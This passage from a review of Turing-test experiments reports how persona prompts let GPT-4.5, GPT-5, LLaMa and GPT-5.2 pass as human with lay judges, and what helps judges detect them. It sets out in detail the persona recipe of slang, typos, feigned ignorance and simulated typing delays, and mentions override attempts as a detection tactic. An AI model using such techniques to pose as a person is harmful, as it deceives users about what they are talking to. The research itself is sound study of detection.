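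The evidence for LLaMa is less solid, and its overall score of 56% combines two groups with different results. Prolific workers picked LLaMa over the real person almost two to one, while students picked it 45% of the time. The students' figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so they may have been guessing or may have had a modest ability to spot LLaMa, and 108 games were too few to tell which.

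Without the persona, the same two models lost to real students in about three games out of four. Their scores with Prolific workers, 42% and 47%, were not significantly below 50%, which would technically count as a pass, but Jones and Bergen didn't treat it as a robust one. GPT-4.5 played only 76 of these games, and its true win rate could have been anywhere from about 31% to 53%. Without the persona, it didn't do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so.

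Students were better than Prolific workers at finding the human against all six machine witnesses, though most students still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student. They shared a campus with the human witness, so they could ask about lunch spots or courses, although the machine's prompt for this group included the current psychology course list. Local knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because students also did better with nearly every other line of questioning. The cause is uncertain because the groups differed in age and probably in much else, and people can't be randomly assigned to be students.

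GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% could also mean that it was not indistinguishable from a person. If two witnesses seemed alike, each would win half the time, so interrogators were responding to some difference between GPT-4.5 and real people, which they mistook for a sign of being human. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in how human they seem in a chat, so one real person would often beat another as well. Turing's criterion also doesn't penalise a high score, since it requires only that interrogators go wrong at least as often with a machine as without one. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done equally well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

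### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes is a short time to question two strangers at once, so the journal version includes a third pre-registered experiment in which every game lasted exactly 15 minutes and interrogators couldn't stop early. The 205 participants, again from Prolific, each played up to four rounds, two as interrogator and two as witness. They completed 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation, nearly three times as many as in the earlier experiments.

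OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen replaced it with GPT-5. They kept LLaMa and ELIZA. GPT-5 and LLaMa both used the persona prompt.

| Machine witness | Wins | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | 89 | 150 | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 84 | 151 | 56% |
| ELIZA | 16 | 95 | 17% |

Interrogators picked the real person over ELIZA in 83% of games, so they could clearly spot a bad imitation. They were right only 41% of the time against GPT-5 and 44% against LLaMa. Sample size is less of a problem here than in the 2024 experiment. Allowing for random error, interrogators' true accuracy was probably no higher than about 49% against GPT-5 and 52% against LLaMa. They may have been slightly better than chance against LLaMa, but the results rule out a useful ability to recognise either model in 15 minutes.

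GPT-5's win over the humans is less certain. Its 59% was only marginally above chance after Jones and Bergen corrected for testing several hypotheses, and LLaMa's 56% was not significantly above chance.

GPT-5's score isn't directly comparable to GPT-4.5's 76% among the earlier Prolific workers. GPT-5 might have scored lower because of the longer conversations, the different model, or a persona prompt that Jones and Bergen had selected because it worked well with other models. GPT-4.5 had been retired, so they couldn't check by testing it in 15-minute conversations.

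LLaMa and ELIZA allow a better comparison, because both played Prolific workers at both lengths. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the 15-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, and the two experiments used different people, but both drops are in the direction expected if extra time helped interrogators a little. The evidence within each experiment is mixed. In the five-minute games, interrogators were more accurate against LLaMa when the conversation lasted longer, but less accurate against ELIZA. In the 15-minute games, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

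Jones and Bergen concluded that time pressure had not produced the original result. That seems right for conversations of this length. The extra ten minutes may have helped interrogators, but not enough for them to beat chance against either language model.

### Judges, stakes and newer models

All three experiments used lay interrogators. This fits Turing's forecast, which concerned an average interrogator, and his later remark that jurors should not be experts on machines, but it leaves open whether specialists could do better. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and how much people said they knew about language models, but undergraduates who say they know a lot are not comparable to researchers who read model output every day. They proposed recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell humans from models. They also suggested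 letting interrogators practise with feedback, which their participants did not get between rounds.

The experiments also did not vary the stakes. Participants won no prize for a correct verdict, and the human witnesses won none for being convincing. Both might try harder for money. Wellyanto and colleagues offered a $10 prize per round in a preliminary study with only human players. If the interrogator was right, the interrogator and the real target received $5 each. Otherwise, the impersonator received the full $10. Researchers could add the same scheme to a standard three-party test at little cost.

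Fifteen minutes is still much shorter than the exchanges in which people come to trust someone online. Jones and Bergen suggested tests lasting one or several hours, partly because these would better show how well a model could sustain a deception.

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran an experiment in Finland with longer sessions and a newer model, GPT-5.2 (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They tested the model in Finnish on volunteers from a university participant database. They predicted in a pre-registration that judges would identify the model at better than chance, because Finnish makes up a small share of the text that language models learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard.

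Segersven and Henttonen's judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. They defined a pass as a result not significantly different from chance, so GPT-5.2 passed. But again, failing to find a difference from chance doesn't show that there was none, and they had far fewer games than Jones and Bergen. If an undecided verdict counts as half right, the judges' true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 35% to 68%. The study also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to show that the judges could catch a poor imitation. However, some kinds of question led to better verdicts than others, which suggests that the judges weren't all guessing.

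The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each on average. Each participant judged one pair of respondents while answering someone else's questions. A judge sent each question to both respondents and read the two answers together before sending the next. Judges in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games saw much longer conversations. GPT-5.2 had instructions to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

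Segersven and Henttonen had GPT-5.2 write its own persona. They gave the model the same description of the experiment that the human participants received and asked it to write a prompt for playing the part. They used the resulting text in every game, adding only the rule about length. GPT-4.5 had lost most of its games when it had to work out for itself how to seem human. The two set-ups aren't equivalent, because GPT-5.2 had an extra step to plan the role, but the result suggests that newer models may not need a person to design the character for them.

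As of October 2026, GPT-5.2 seems to be the newest model with a published three-party result. OpenAI and its competitors have released more capable models since, but nobody appears to have tested them in hundreds of games with a weak program for comparison.

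## How did the machines convince the judges?

The most convincing machines in Jones and Bergen's experiments played much the same character, a young person who typed short, careless messages and didn't claim to know much. This suited the judges, most of whom chatted about everyday life and then based their decisions on how the witness wrote.

### The persona prompt, part by part

Jones and Bergen published the full prompt they gave GPT-4 in the two-party experiment of 2024. It begins by casting the model as a paid Prolific participant who is happy to be chatting to strangers and isn't really going to try to seem human. That last instruction makes sense in a Turing test because judges often call a witness a machine for trying too hard.

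The character is young and a bit sassy, and may flatter the interrogator, make fun of them or swear. It types mostly in lower case with little punctuation, misspells words from typing fast, and never writes a full sentence where a word or two would do. It occasionally uses current slang such as "bet" and "fr" (for real), but never "mate" or "innit", which the prompt lists as dated. It is bad at maths and readily admits when it doesn't know something.

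Other lines in the prompt tell the model not to overuse slang or spelling errors, especially at the start, because people take a while to relax with a stranger. Its personality should come across subtly, without seeming forced. Jones and Bergen had learned this restraint from the public game. Their best prompt there was a light revision of an earlier one, mainly to make the character less informal, and it raised the pass rate from 39% to 49.7%. Similar edits to other prompts didn't help.

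The rest of the prompt contains the rules that human players saw, a description of the chat window, and news from after the model's training text ends, including the latest Super Bowl score and the top three songs in the American charts. For each game, the software added a common American first name, a city and the local time there. It favored cities that had sent many visitors to the public site and where people were likely to be free at that hour. The prompt also tells the model to guess if the interrogator asks about the weather, and to keep most messages shorter than 30 characters.

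The machines waited about 0.3 seconds per character before each reply, which imitated a typing speed of about 40 words a minute. At that speed, a reply of the maximum 300 characters would take more than a minute and a half, almost a third of the game, so short messages kept the conversation moving and also looked casual. The timing seems to have been realistic, since Jones and Bergen found that interrogators in the public game cited slow replies as a reason for a "human" verdict about equally often for people and machines.

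But realistic timing wasn't essential. In 2025, Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, had 50 people each read 50 transcripts of finished games, with no record of delays. The readers judged GPT-4o human 84% of the time when it played the young character, compared with 73% for real people. Its success depended heavily on its instructions. The figure was 64% when it played a sarcastic, moody character, and 30% with a minimal prompt that told it only to take part in a Turing test and persuade the interrogator. The readers judged ELIZA human just 12% of the time, so they weren't accepting everything.

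### Spelling errors and temperature

None of these studies removed the parts of the prompt one at a time, so nobody knows how much the slang, the ignorance or the news list contributed. Jones and Bergen came closest with two small experiments in the public game, each comparing witnesses that differed in one setting. The first varied the number of spelling and grammar errors they asked for, and the second varied temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model nearly always picks the most likely next word at a low temperature and more often picks a less likely one at a high temperature.

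| Character | Setting | Pass rate (games) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, second version | No errors | 20% (90) |
| | Few errors | 24% (90) |
| Young, first version | Some errors | 12% (16) |
| | Many errors | 39% (90) |
| Young, second version | Few errors | 35% (57) |
| | Some errors | 50% (855) |
| Sarcastic, first version | Temperature 0.2 | 29% (35) |
| | Temperature 0.5 | 35% (92) |
| | Temperature 1.0 | 31% (446) |
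| Sarcastic, second version | Temperature 0.7 | 23% (146) |
| | Temperature 1.0 | 24% (90) |
| Young, second version | Temperature 0.7 | 30% (80) |
| | Temperature 1.0 | 50% (855) |

In all three comparisons, the version with more errors had the higher pass rate. However, the four-point gap for the sarcastic character could easily be chance, and one of the other witnesses played only 16 games. Temperature had no consistent effect. It made little difference to the sarcastic character, while the young character did much better at 1.0 than at 0.7.

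Even the larger gaps are hard to trust. The site favored early winners, so a witness with an unlucky start had little chance to recover, and its final score would tend to be too low. The winning witness also played mostly against newcomers, while several others mostly met people who had played before. Interrogators became more accurate with practice in the published version of the study, so the winner may have had easier opponents.

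### What the judges asked, and the reasons they gave

Turing's sample questions concerned poetry, arithmetic and chess. In the three-party experiments, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or personal life. They probed social and emotional qualities, such as opinions, humour and experiences, in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. (The figures add up to more than 100% because an interrogator could do several of these things in one game.)

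The two-party games had a similar pattern. In the 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen found small talk in 36% of games, social and emotional questions in 25%, and questions testing knowledge and reasoning in 13%. Volunteers in the public game tested knowledge and reasoning more often, in 23% of 783 sampled games, perhaps because more of them were interested in language models, but they still made small talk more often than they tested knowledge and reasoning. Small talk is easy for a language model with an invented life story, and judges who asked about logic or maths tended to give more accurate verdicts.

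The judges' explanations also mostly concerned style and personality. In the 2024 experiment, 43% of the reasons they gave concerned linguistic style, such as spelling, capital letters and tone. Another 24% concerned social and emotional qualities like personality and humour, and 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. These shares are rough, because two people sorted the reasons by hand and agreed on only about half of the labels.

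The same behavior could convince one interrogator that a witness was human and another that it was a machine. One interrogator was completely certain that GPT-4 was human because it took a while to google Addis Ababa. Another was completely certain that a real person was a machine, partly because the replies were slow. In the public game, interrogators judged witnesses to be machines for being too formal or too informal, too wordy or too brief, and for grammar that was too good or unconvincingly bad.

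Still, much of the machines' success came from the writing style their prompts gave them. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators in the public game often mentioned an informal tone when they judged a machine to be human, but rarely when they correctly recognised a person. For real people, they more often cited a plausible life story. Rathi and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which a judge was fully confident that GPT-4o was human because it wrote "hbu" and "prob", a kind of spelling that came from its persona prompt.

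### Why ignorance now looks human

ELIZA could not do arithmetic or name a capital city, so for decades a correct answer to a factual question was good evidence of a human. Chatbots can now answer almost anything, and people who have used ChatGPT expect a machine to be knowledgeable, polite and grammatical, so a witness who says "no idea lol" seems less like one. Some interrogators in the public game even judged ELIZA human because it seemed too bad to be a current AI model.

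Such verdicts rest on the sound principle that an answer is evidence for a human if people give it more often than machines do. Suppose 30% of people would say they don't know the capital of Ethiopia, but only 1% of chatbots would. A judge who hears "no idea" should then multiply the odds that the witness is human by 30. But if someone has instructed the chatbot to say "no idea" as often as people do, the multiplier falls to one and the answer is worthless as evidence. The judge can't see the instruction, so still multiplies the odds by 30.

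Turing foresaw part of this when he suggested that a machine should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Feigning ignorance is much easier than feigning knowledge, since one line in a prompt can make an able model seem bad at maths, but ELIZA could not have been prompted to do maths well. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that he didn't think this was the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. Hiding knowledge believably still takes some ability, because a model has to show the gaps that a particular person would have. AI21's bots failed to do this when they gave fitting answers in languages they claimed not to understand.

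### The clues that judges miss

A judge may fail to tell a machine from a person because the machine's text contains no clues, or because the judge doesn't use the clues it contains. An ordinary Turing test can't separate these explanations, since both lead to the same wrong verdict. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) measured them separately by treating the verdict as a problem of information processing.

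Zhao and colleagues used written answers instead of conversations. People, GPT-4 and GPT-5 read short stories about deception, irony or misunderstanding and explained what a character was thinking or doing. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't identify the human by a mistake, and paired each machine answer with a human one. 1,904 people judged the pairs with GPT-4 and 1,920 judged the pairs with GPT-5. Each person judged one pair. Half had to pick the human answer and half the machine answer, and all explained their choice.

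The measure of success was sensitivity, or *d′*, which separates skill from a habit of favoring one option:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is how often judges chose the first answer when it was right, *F* is how often they chose it when it was wrong, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Judges who always choose the first answer have equal values of *H* and *F*, so their sensitivity is zero. A judge who favors neither position and has a sensitivity of 1 is right about 69% of the time.

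| Judges' task | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the machine | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Pick the human | 1.10 | 0.27 |

Judges were right about three-quarters of the time against GPT-4. Against GPT-5, they were right about two-thirds of the time when looking for the machine and slightly more than half the time when looking for the human.

The clues had not disappeared nearly as much. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to identify the machine's answer from 12 features of the text, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It was 98% accurate for GPT-4 and still 92.5% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also did well as a judge, with a sensitivity of about 2 in both tasks. So the human judges struggled with GPT-5 mostly because they failed to use information that was in the text.

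The judges seem to have been looking for the previous generation's faults. GPT-4's answers were much longer than people's, and judges rightly treated length as a sign of a machine. Length no longer distinguished GPT-5's answers from people's, but judges still relied on it and gave too little weight to dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors. People who often used chatbots didn't make this mistake when they had to pick the machine, which suggests that exposure helps people update their expectations.

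The study also compared the reasons judges gave with the features that predicted their choices. For GPT-4, the two matched moderately well, scoring about 0.63 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For GPT-5, judges who had to pick the machine did no better than chance at naming the features that had guided them. Judges' stated reasons are therefore useful but incomplete evidence of how they decided.

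Nobody had asked the models in this study to imitate a person, and the judges couldn't question them, so the study can't show how many clues remain in a chat with a well-prompted model. But it helps explain why the persona prompt worked. Jones and Bergen had told their models to write briefly, make typing errors and skip punctuation, which would hide several of the clearest differences that Zhao and colleagues later measured.

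### Who deserves the credit?

If GPT-4.5 wins most of its games with a persona and loses most of them without one, perhaps the person who wrote the persona passed the test. The prompt contains much social knowledge, including which slang is out of date. Jones and Bergen had also refined it during the public game, so the judges' reactions helped shape it.

GPT-4 had to produce every answer itself, because Jones and Bergen did not know what an interrogator would ask. Weizenbaum, by contrast, wrote ELIZA's replies in advance as templates. The choice of model mattered too. In the public game, GPT-4 had a higher pass rate than GPT-3.5 with each of the four prompts that Jones and Bergen list for both. With the winning prompt, GPT-3.5 passed in only 14% of games, but it played just 28, and its 50% pass rate in the controlled experiment complicates the comparison. The prompt writers reported that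 small edits had unexpected effects and that it was often hard to say what made a prompt work, so they were searching for a good character as much as designing one.

Jones and Bergen reply that the objection draws a distinction without a difference. They are right if the question is whether people can be fooled. Anyone who wants to deceive strangers can write a prompt or copy a published one, and the fact that a human invented the character does not make those strangers any safer.

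The distinction does matter to what a model can do unaided, as Bergen meant when he remarked that the models may be less able to work out how to seem human. The short prompt gave them the goal, but they mostly failed to find a good way to reach it. People can be bad at this too. Players of "Human or Not?" who pretended to be bots had a clear goal and no coaching, and their partners usually recognized them as human.

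Bergen's remark also describes models of a particular period. GPT-5.2 succeeded in Finnish with a persona it had written itself, but this is weak evidence that the gap has closed, because the experiment was small and didn't include a human-written persona for comparison. A larger test could easily have a model write its own instructions.

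## When can people still tell?

Chatbots of the GPT-4 era have also failed Turing tests. In two three-party tests first reported in 2025, interrogators correctly identified a version of GPT-4 as the machine in 90% and 97% of games. In Jones and Bergen's two-party experiment, by contrast, interrogators could barely tell GPT-4 from a person. The tests differed in their prompts, time limits and judges, so comparing them gives some idea of what helps people recognize a machine.

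### Two tests that GPT-4 failed

Restrepo Echavarría ran the smaller test, with ten games over WhatsApp, each about seven minutes long. Interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of them. If they had been guessing, the probability of getting exactly nine right would have been only 0.98%, so guessing is an unlikely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues mistakenly describe this figure as the probability that ChatGPT-4 would pass.

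Ten games are too few to show how much better than guessing the interrogators were. Their true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, and the low end is roughly what we would expect from GPT-4's two-party score. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes both the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test and Restrepo Echavarría's claim that nobody had run a minimally serious version before. The interrogators said they had recognised the machine because it answered more intelligently than the person, a clue that a persona prompt removes.

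The larger test is much harder to dismiss. Temtsin and colleagues brought participants to the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and put the interrogator and the human witness in separate rooms. The interrogator had two laptops, one for talking to the human and one for talking to the chatbot, and could talk for as long as they liked. They gave their verdict by sticking a note reading "HUMAN" on one laptop and a note reading "COMPUTER" on the other. Everyone practised with the chat software first and took part only once. The researchers turned away people from the computer science and philosophy departments to keep out experts.

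Interrogators identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games. Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 games in which a man pretended to be a woman, to obtain the benchmark that Turing had proposed. Interrogators were right in only 16 of these. GPT-4-Turbo therefore fooled interrogators in 3% of its games (*m*), far short of the men's 57% (*h*).

The value of *h* is useful because Jones and Bergen never measured it. If men would also fool 57% of interrogators elsewhere, GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% would satisfy Turing's criterion, and GPT-5's 59% would be roughly level with the men's rate. The comparison is loose because the rules and the people differed, and with 37 games the true value of *h* could be anywhere from about 41% to 72%.

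### Model, prompt, time or judges?

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes, but their own data give this little support. Their interrogators took nearly 14 minutes on average to find the machine and 24 minutes to decide who was the woman. However, the length of a game didn't predict whether the verdict was right, and the interrogators were correct in all four games that ended within five minutes. With only one mistake in the machine games, the analysis could hardly have found an effect of time in those games. Jones and Bergen's later games lasted 15 minutes, slightly longer than the average machine game in Temtsin's study, and their interrogators still did no better than chance.

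The choice of model can't explain much either. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but it belongs to the same family as the GPT-4 that passed as human in 54% of two-party games.

The prompt is a more plausible explanation. It instructed GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a University of Canterbury student, answer in formal language in at most two sentences, and rarely ask questions back. It also called for frequent grammatical errors, which fits oddly with formal language. Jones and Bergen's persona was almost the opposite, with lower-case slang and replies of a few words. When they gave GPT-4o no persona, it won only 17% of its games against students, much closer to the 3% at Canterbury than to the scores of their models that had one.

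Timing may also have given the machine away. The prompt included an instruction to pause before answering, as a person would, but a language model can't time its own messages, and the paper describes no delay added by the software. If GPT-4-Turbo answered long questions within a second or two, interrogators could have identified it by its speed without reading the answers closely.

The judges also had an advantage unrelated to skill, because they were from the same university as the human witness, while the prompt gave the machine the university's name but no facts about life there. In San Diego, by contrast, Jones and Bergen had given their machines the current list of psychology courses.

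Judges therefore most likely identified the model because its prompt disguised it poorly, though unrealistic timing and their local knowledge may have helped. Nobody has tested this by repeating the Canterbury experiment with Jones and Bergen's persona and delays. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may extend to other language models, but a result that depends this much on the prompt is weak evidence of what even the same model could do with a better one.

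### Paying people to get it right

In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tested the same model under easy and demanding conditions. They recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

In the simple test, a participant chatted with one partner for two minutes and received a flat 50 cents. The partner was always a machine, though participants didn't know this. In the enhanced test, a participant talked to a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes. If the verdict was right, the participant and the human witness each received another 50 cents, so both had a reason to try. Each read instructions for only their own role, and a short quiz removed people who hadn't paid attention. Rahimov and colleagues ran each test with and without a persona prompt. The table gives the number of correct verdicts:

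| Machine | Simple test | Enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Without persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| With persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

Judges did about 25 points better in the enhanced test, with or without the persona, and chance alone would produce either gap less than 5% of the time. The persona lowered their scores by more than 20 points in both tests.

Part of the improvement could come from the scoring, because only the simple test penalised participants who tended to answer "human". If real people would have passed as human in 70% of simple tests, which is typical of other studies, the formula for converting two-party scores into three-party ones roughly predicts that judges in the enhanced test would be right 69% of the time without the persona and 57% with it. The actual figures were 93% and 71%. With so few games, the 71% could be due to chance, but the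 93% is well above its prediction, so something other than the scoring must have helped, at least when the machine had no persona.

The experiment can't show which change helped people tell, because the extra time, the bonus, the quiz and the chance to compare two witnesses were all introduced together. Rahimov and colleagues emphasise the comparison, but a fair test of its effect would change only that.

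The study also used a very weak model, Llama 3.2 1B, which is several hundred times smaller than the LLaMa model that judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments picked as human about as often as they picked the real person. With a persona, it fooled 29% of judges in the enhanced test, about the same share of Prolific workers as ELIZA had fooled. The study shows that motivated judges can catch a poor imitator, but not that a 50-cent reward would help them against GPT-4.5.

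### Which questions worked in Finland

Segersven and Henttonen had expected their Finnish judges to do well, partly because Finnish text is scarce and partly because of earlier imitation games among people. In those games, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Language had also been the most reliable clue in such games, since outsiders tended not to have quite mastered the local way of talking.

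With GPT-5.2, language became the worst clue. After each question, judges gave a provisional verdict and a reason, which produced 178 verdicts in all. Segersven and Henttonen sorted them by the kind of evidence the judge had used and gave each kind a score:

(right − wrong) / (right + wrong + undecided)

The score is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and around 0 if judges are guessing.

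| Evidence the judge used | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Style, slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Memories, feelings, tastes and routines | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on style were wrong significantly more often than right. Most of these errors came from treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Of the 23 verdicts in which a judge cited it this way, 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In one typical case, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answered in loose, chatty Finnish, and the other recommended exercise and an early investment in Bitcoin. The judge chose the chatty one as the human because of a missing comma and a spoken form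 equivalent to "gonna". That witness was GPT-5.2, prompted with a persona it had written for itself that called for everyday expressions and incomplete sentences.

Verdicts based on evidence about the witness's inner life were modestly more accurate than guessing. Verdicts based on the limits of language models scored highest, but there were only 24 of them and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The judges didn't seem to realise which evidence was good. Half of them started with style, and judges who at some point used personal or physical evidence were less confident in their final verdicts than judges who didn't.

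Segersven and Henttonen also cite an earlier Turing test among rock climbers. The language model got the sport's slang and facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. That fits the idea of asking about bodily experiences, although questions about the physical world made no difference in Finland, where judges tried them only 14 times.

### Odd remarks, overrides, logic and local knowledge

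In Jones and Bergen's three-party games, interrogators tended to be most accurate when they said something strange and watched the reaction, or tried to make the witness drop its instructions and obey the interrogator instead. Small talk was more popular among English-speaking judges but less effective. Both of the more accurate approaches move the conversation away from situations the model has been prepared for. A bizarre message from a stranger will often just baffle a person, whereas a language model has learned to reply sensibly to almost anything. Questions about logic and maths also worked comparatively well in the two-party games.

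Shared local knowledge probably helped in San Diego and at Canterbury, but it helps only if the judge knows the answer too. Someone who asks a stranger about the weather in a distant city can't easily tell a real report from a plausible guess. In the enhanced test of Rahimov and colleagues, weather was the most common topic, and judges who discussed it with the disguised machine were right in 8 of 11 games, about the same rate as the other judges.

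As with the tactics in "Human or Not?", these findings are only correlations, because judges picked their own questions. The Finnish categories also rely on the judges' own explanations, and the two researchers who sorted them initially disagreed about 39% of the verdicts. An experiment could establish whether the link is causal by telling randomly chosen interrogators which questions to ask.

Any advice based on these results may also date quickly. Asking for a word spelled backwards was sensible in 2023, but newer models handle it easily. Publishing a list of good questions also helps people writing persona prompts as much as it helps judges. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) withheld their detailed list of telltale signs because they didn't want developers to tune their systems to it.

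### Does knowing about chatbots help?

In the published version of the public-game study, which began in 2023, interrogators who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at detecting the models. Jones and Bergen's controlled experiments did not confirm the effect of knowledge about language models. Hager and colleagues report that frequent chatbot use didn't consistently help in the five-minute three-party games either.

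In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with written answers, judges who often used chatbots were no better than others at telling GPT-4's answers from human ones. With GPT-5, they were better at identifying the machine's answer but not the human's. Experience may matter more when the obvious signs of machine writing are gone, but one positive result out of four is weak evidence.

Training differs from self-rated knowledge and frequent use. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day for recipes may never have to decide whether a message came from a machine. Knowledge can also go out of date. Most people who signed up for the experiment with Finnish judges used language models at least monthly, yet many judges still believed that a model couldn't write casual Finnish.

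Practice may have helped in the public game, but Rahimov and colleagues note that interrogators in the three-party experiments became less accurate in later rounds. They suggest that people who had spotted one machine expected the next to behave the same way, when it might be running on a different model. Participants also played without feedback, so it is still unclear whether a few dozen games with feedback would make an ordinary person a good judge.

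### Judging a conversation from the outside

People often read a chatbot's words without being able to question it, for instance in an exchange between strangers on a forum. In what researchers call a displaced test, a person likewise asks no questions and judges who is human by reading the transcript of a finished game. In an inverted test, the judge is a machine.

An early experiment gave transcripts to human readers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All three were less accurate than the interrogators who had asked the questions, and their overall accuracy was below chance. They also judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did real people. The human readers in *Judging the Judges* did the same for GPT-4o with a persona. Some of the drop in accuracy is probably because someone reading a transcript can't follow up on a suspicious answer.

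Machine judges have improved a great deal. In the first series of experiments by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 had to pick the human's answer from a pair and was right only about 30% of the time. It treated length as a sign of a human, when the longer answers tended to be the machine's. GPT-5 judged the second series more accurately than people did.

Hager and colleagues tried the same thing with real conversations. They took 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party games and asked various programs which of the two witnesses was human. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. The table shows how much depended on the persona:

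| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The persona misled the language models much as it misled people, though the models' accuracy stayed above 50%. Smaller and older models were poor judges. GPT-3.5 was right only 40% of the time, so it usually mistook the machine for the human.

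GPTZero, a commercial detector, was the most accurate, at 89% when it received only the witnesses' messages, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. Hager and colleagues attribute this to its method. Such detectors estimate how likely a language model would be to produce each word after the ones before it, and treat very predictable text as machine-written. Slang and missing capitals apparently don't hide this predictability. But GPTZero was right in only 59% of the games with ELIZA, whose canned phrases don't come from a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

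So the five-minute conversations did contain enough information to expose the machines, including those with a persona. The human judges missed it, as Zhao and colleagues had found with written answers. A skeptic could object that the detectors had an unfair advantage, because the best ones were released after the witnesses they judged and may have learned from similar text. Nobody in this study tested whether the detectors can recognise the newest models.

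Someone chatting online has to judge one partner alone, which is harder than choosing between two transcripts. When GPTZero classified one witness at a time, its accuracy fell to 77%. Suppose that 50 of a person's next 1,000 chat partners are machines and that the detector is right 77% of the time about both kinds. It will correctly flag about 39 machines but also about 219 people, so only 15% of its warnings would be right. People who suspect nothing probably also draw out fewer clues than interrogators who are trying to expose a machine, which would make detection in ordinary conversations harder still.

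*Human or Machine?* found the opposite for speech. People who listened to recorded dialogues judged them correctly 73% of the time. Nine AI models that could process audio averaged 45%, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several models classified nearly every dialogue as human.

### Conditions that help or hinder detection

In the table below, "causal" means researchers assigned the condition at random or compared judges on the same conversations. "Correlated" means judges chose the condition or already had it, so something else about them may explain the result.

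| Condition | Effect on detection | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has a good persona prompt | Lowers it a lot | Causal (Jones and Bergen) |
| Games last 15 minutes instead of five | Little change, perhaps a small rise | Unclear, because the experiments used different people |
| Two witnesses, more time, a bonus and a quiz | Raise it together | Possibly causal as a package, with separate effects unknown (Rahimov and colleagues) |
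| The judge asks the questions instead of reading a transcript | Raises it | Probably causal |
| A statistical detector judges the transcript | Raises it, except with ELIZA | Causal for the conversations tested (Hager and colleagues) |
| The judge treats slang as a sign of a human | Lowers it | Correlated (Segersven and Henttonen) |
| The judge looks for a personal life or known machine weaknesses | Raises it slightly | Correlated (Segersven and Henttonen) |
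| The judge uses odd remarks, override attempts or logic | Raises it | Correlated |
| The judge and the human witness share local knowledge | Probably raises it | Correlated |
| The judge knows a lot about language models | Inconsistent | Correlated |
| The judge has played before | Rose in the public game, fell in the three-party games | Correlated |

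## Do the results show able machines or gullible judges?

A high score in a Turing test could mean that the machine imitates people well or that the judges are easy to fool. Carelessness and a general readiness to say "human" can't explain the main results, but many judges relied on misleading clues, especially informal writing, which a prompt can easily produce. The objection that style fooled the judges is therefore largely right, although style seems to have worked best for machines that could also hold a sensible conversation.

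### The gullibility objection

Jones and Bergen trace the complaint that the test is too easy to the philosopher Keith Gunderson, writing in 1964, and to a 2016 article by Gary Marcus, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso. They also link it to the ELIZA effect, for which they cite a 2023 article by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer on whether language models understand. As an argument, the objection goes roughly like this:

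1. A machine's score depends on the judges as well as on the machine.
2. People readily attribute human qualities to programs, even very simple ones.
3. A poor imitation can therefore get a high score.
4. So a high score is weak evidence that a machine imitates people well.

The first premise is true of every Turing test. Jones and Bergen even count it as a reason to run one. They cite Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who made the point in their 1995 critique that the test also probes what its human players assume about people.

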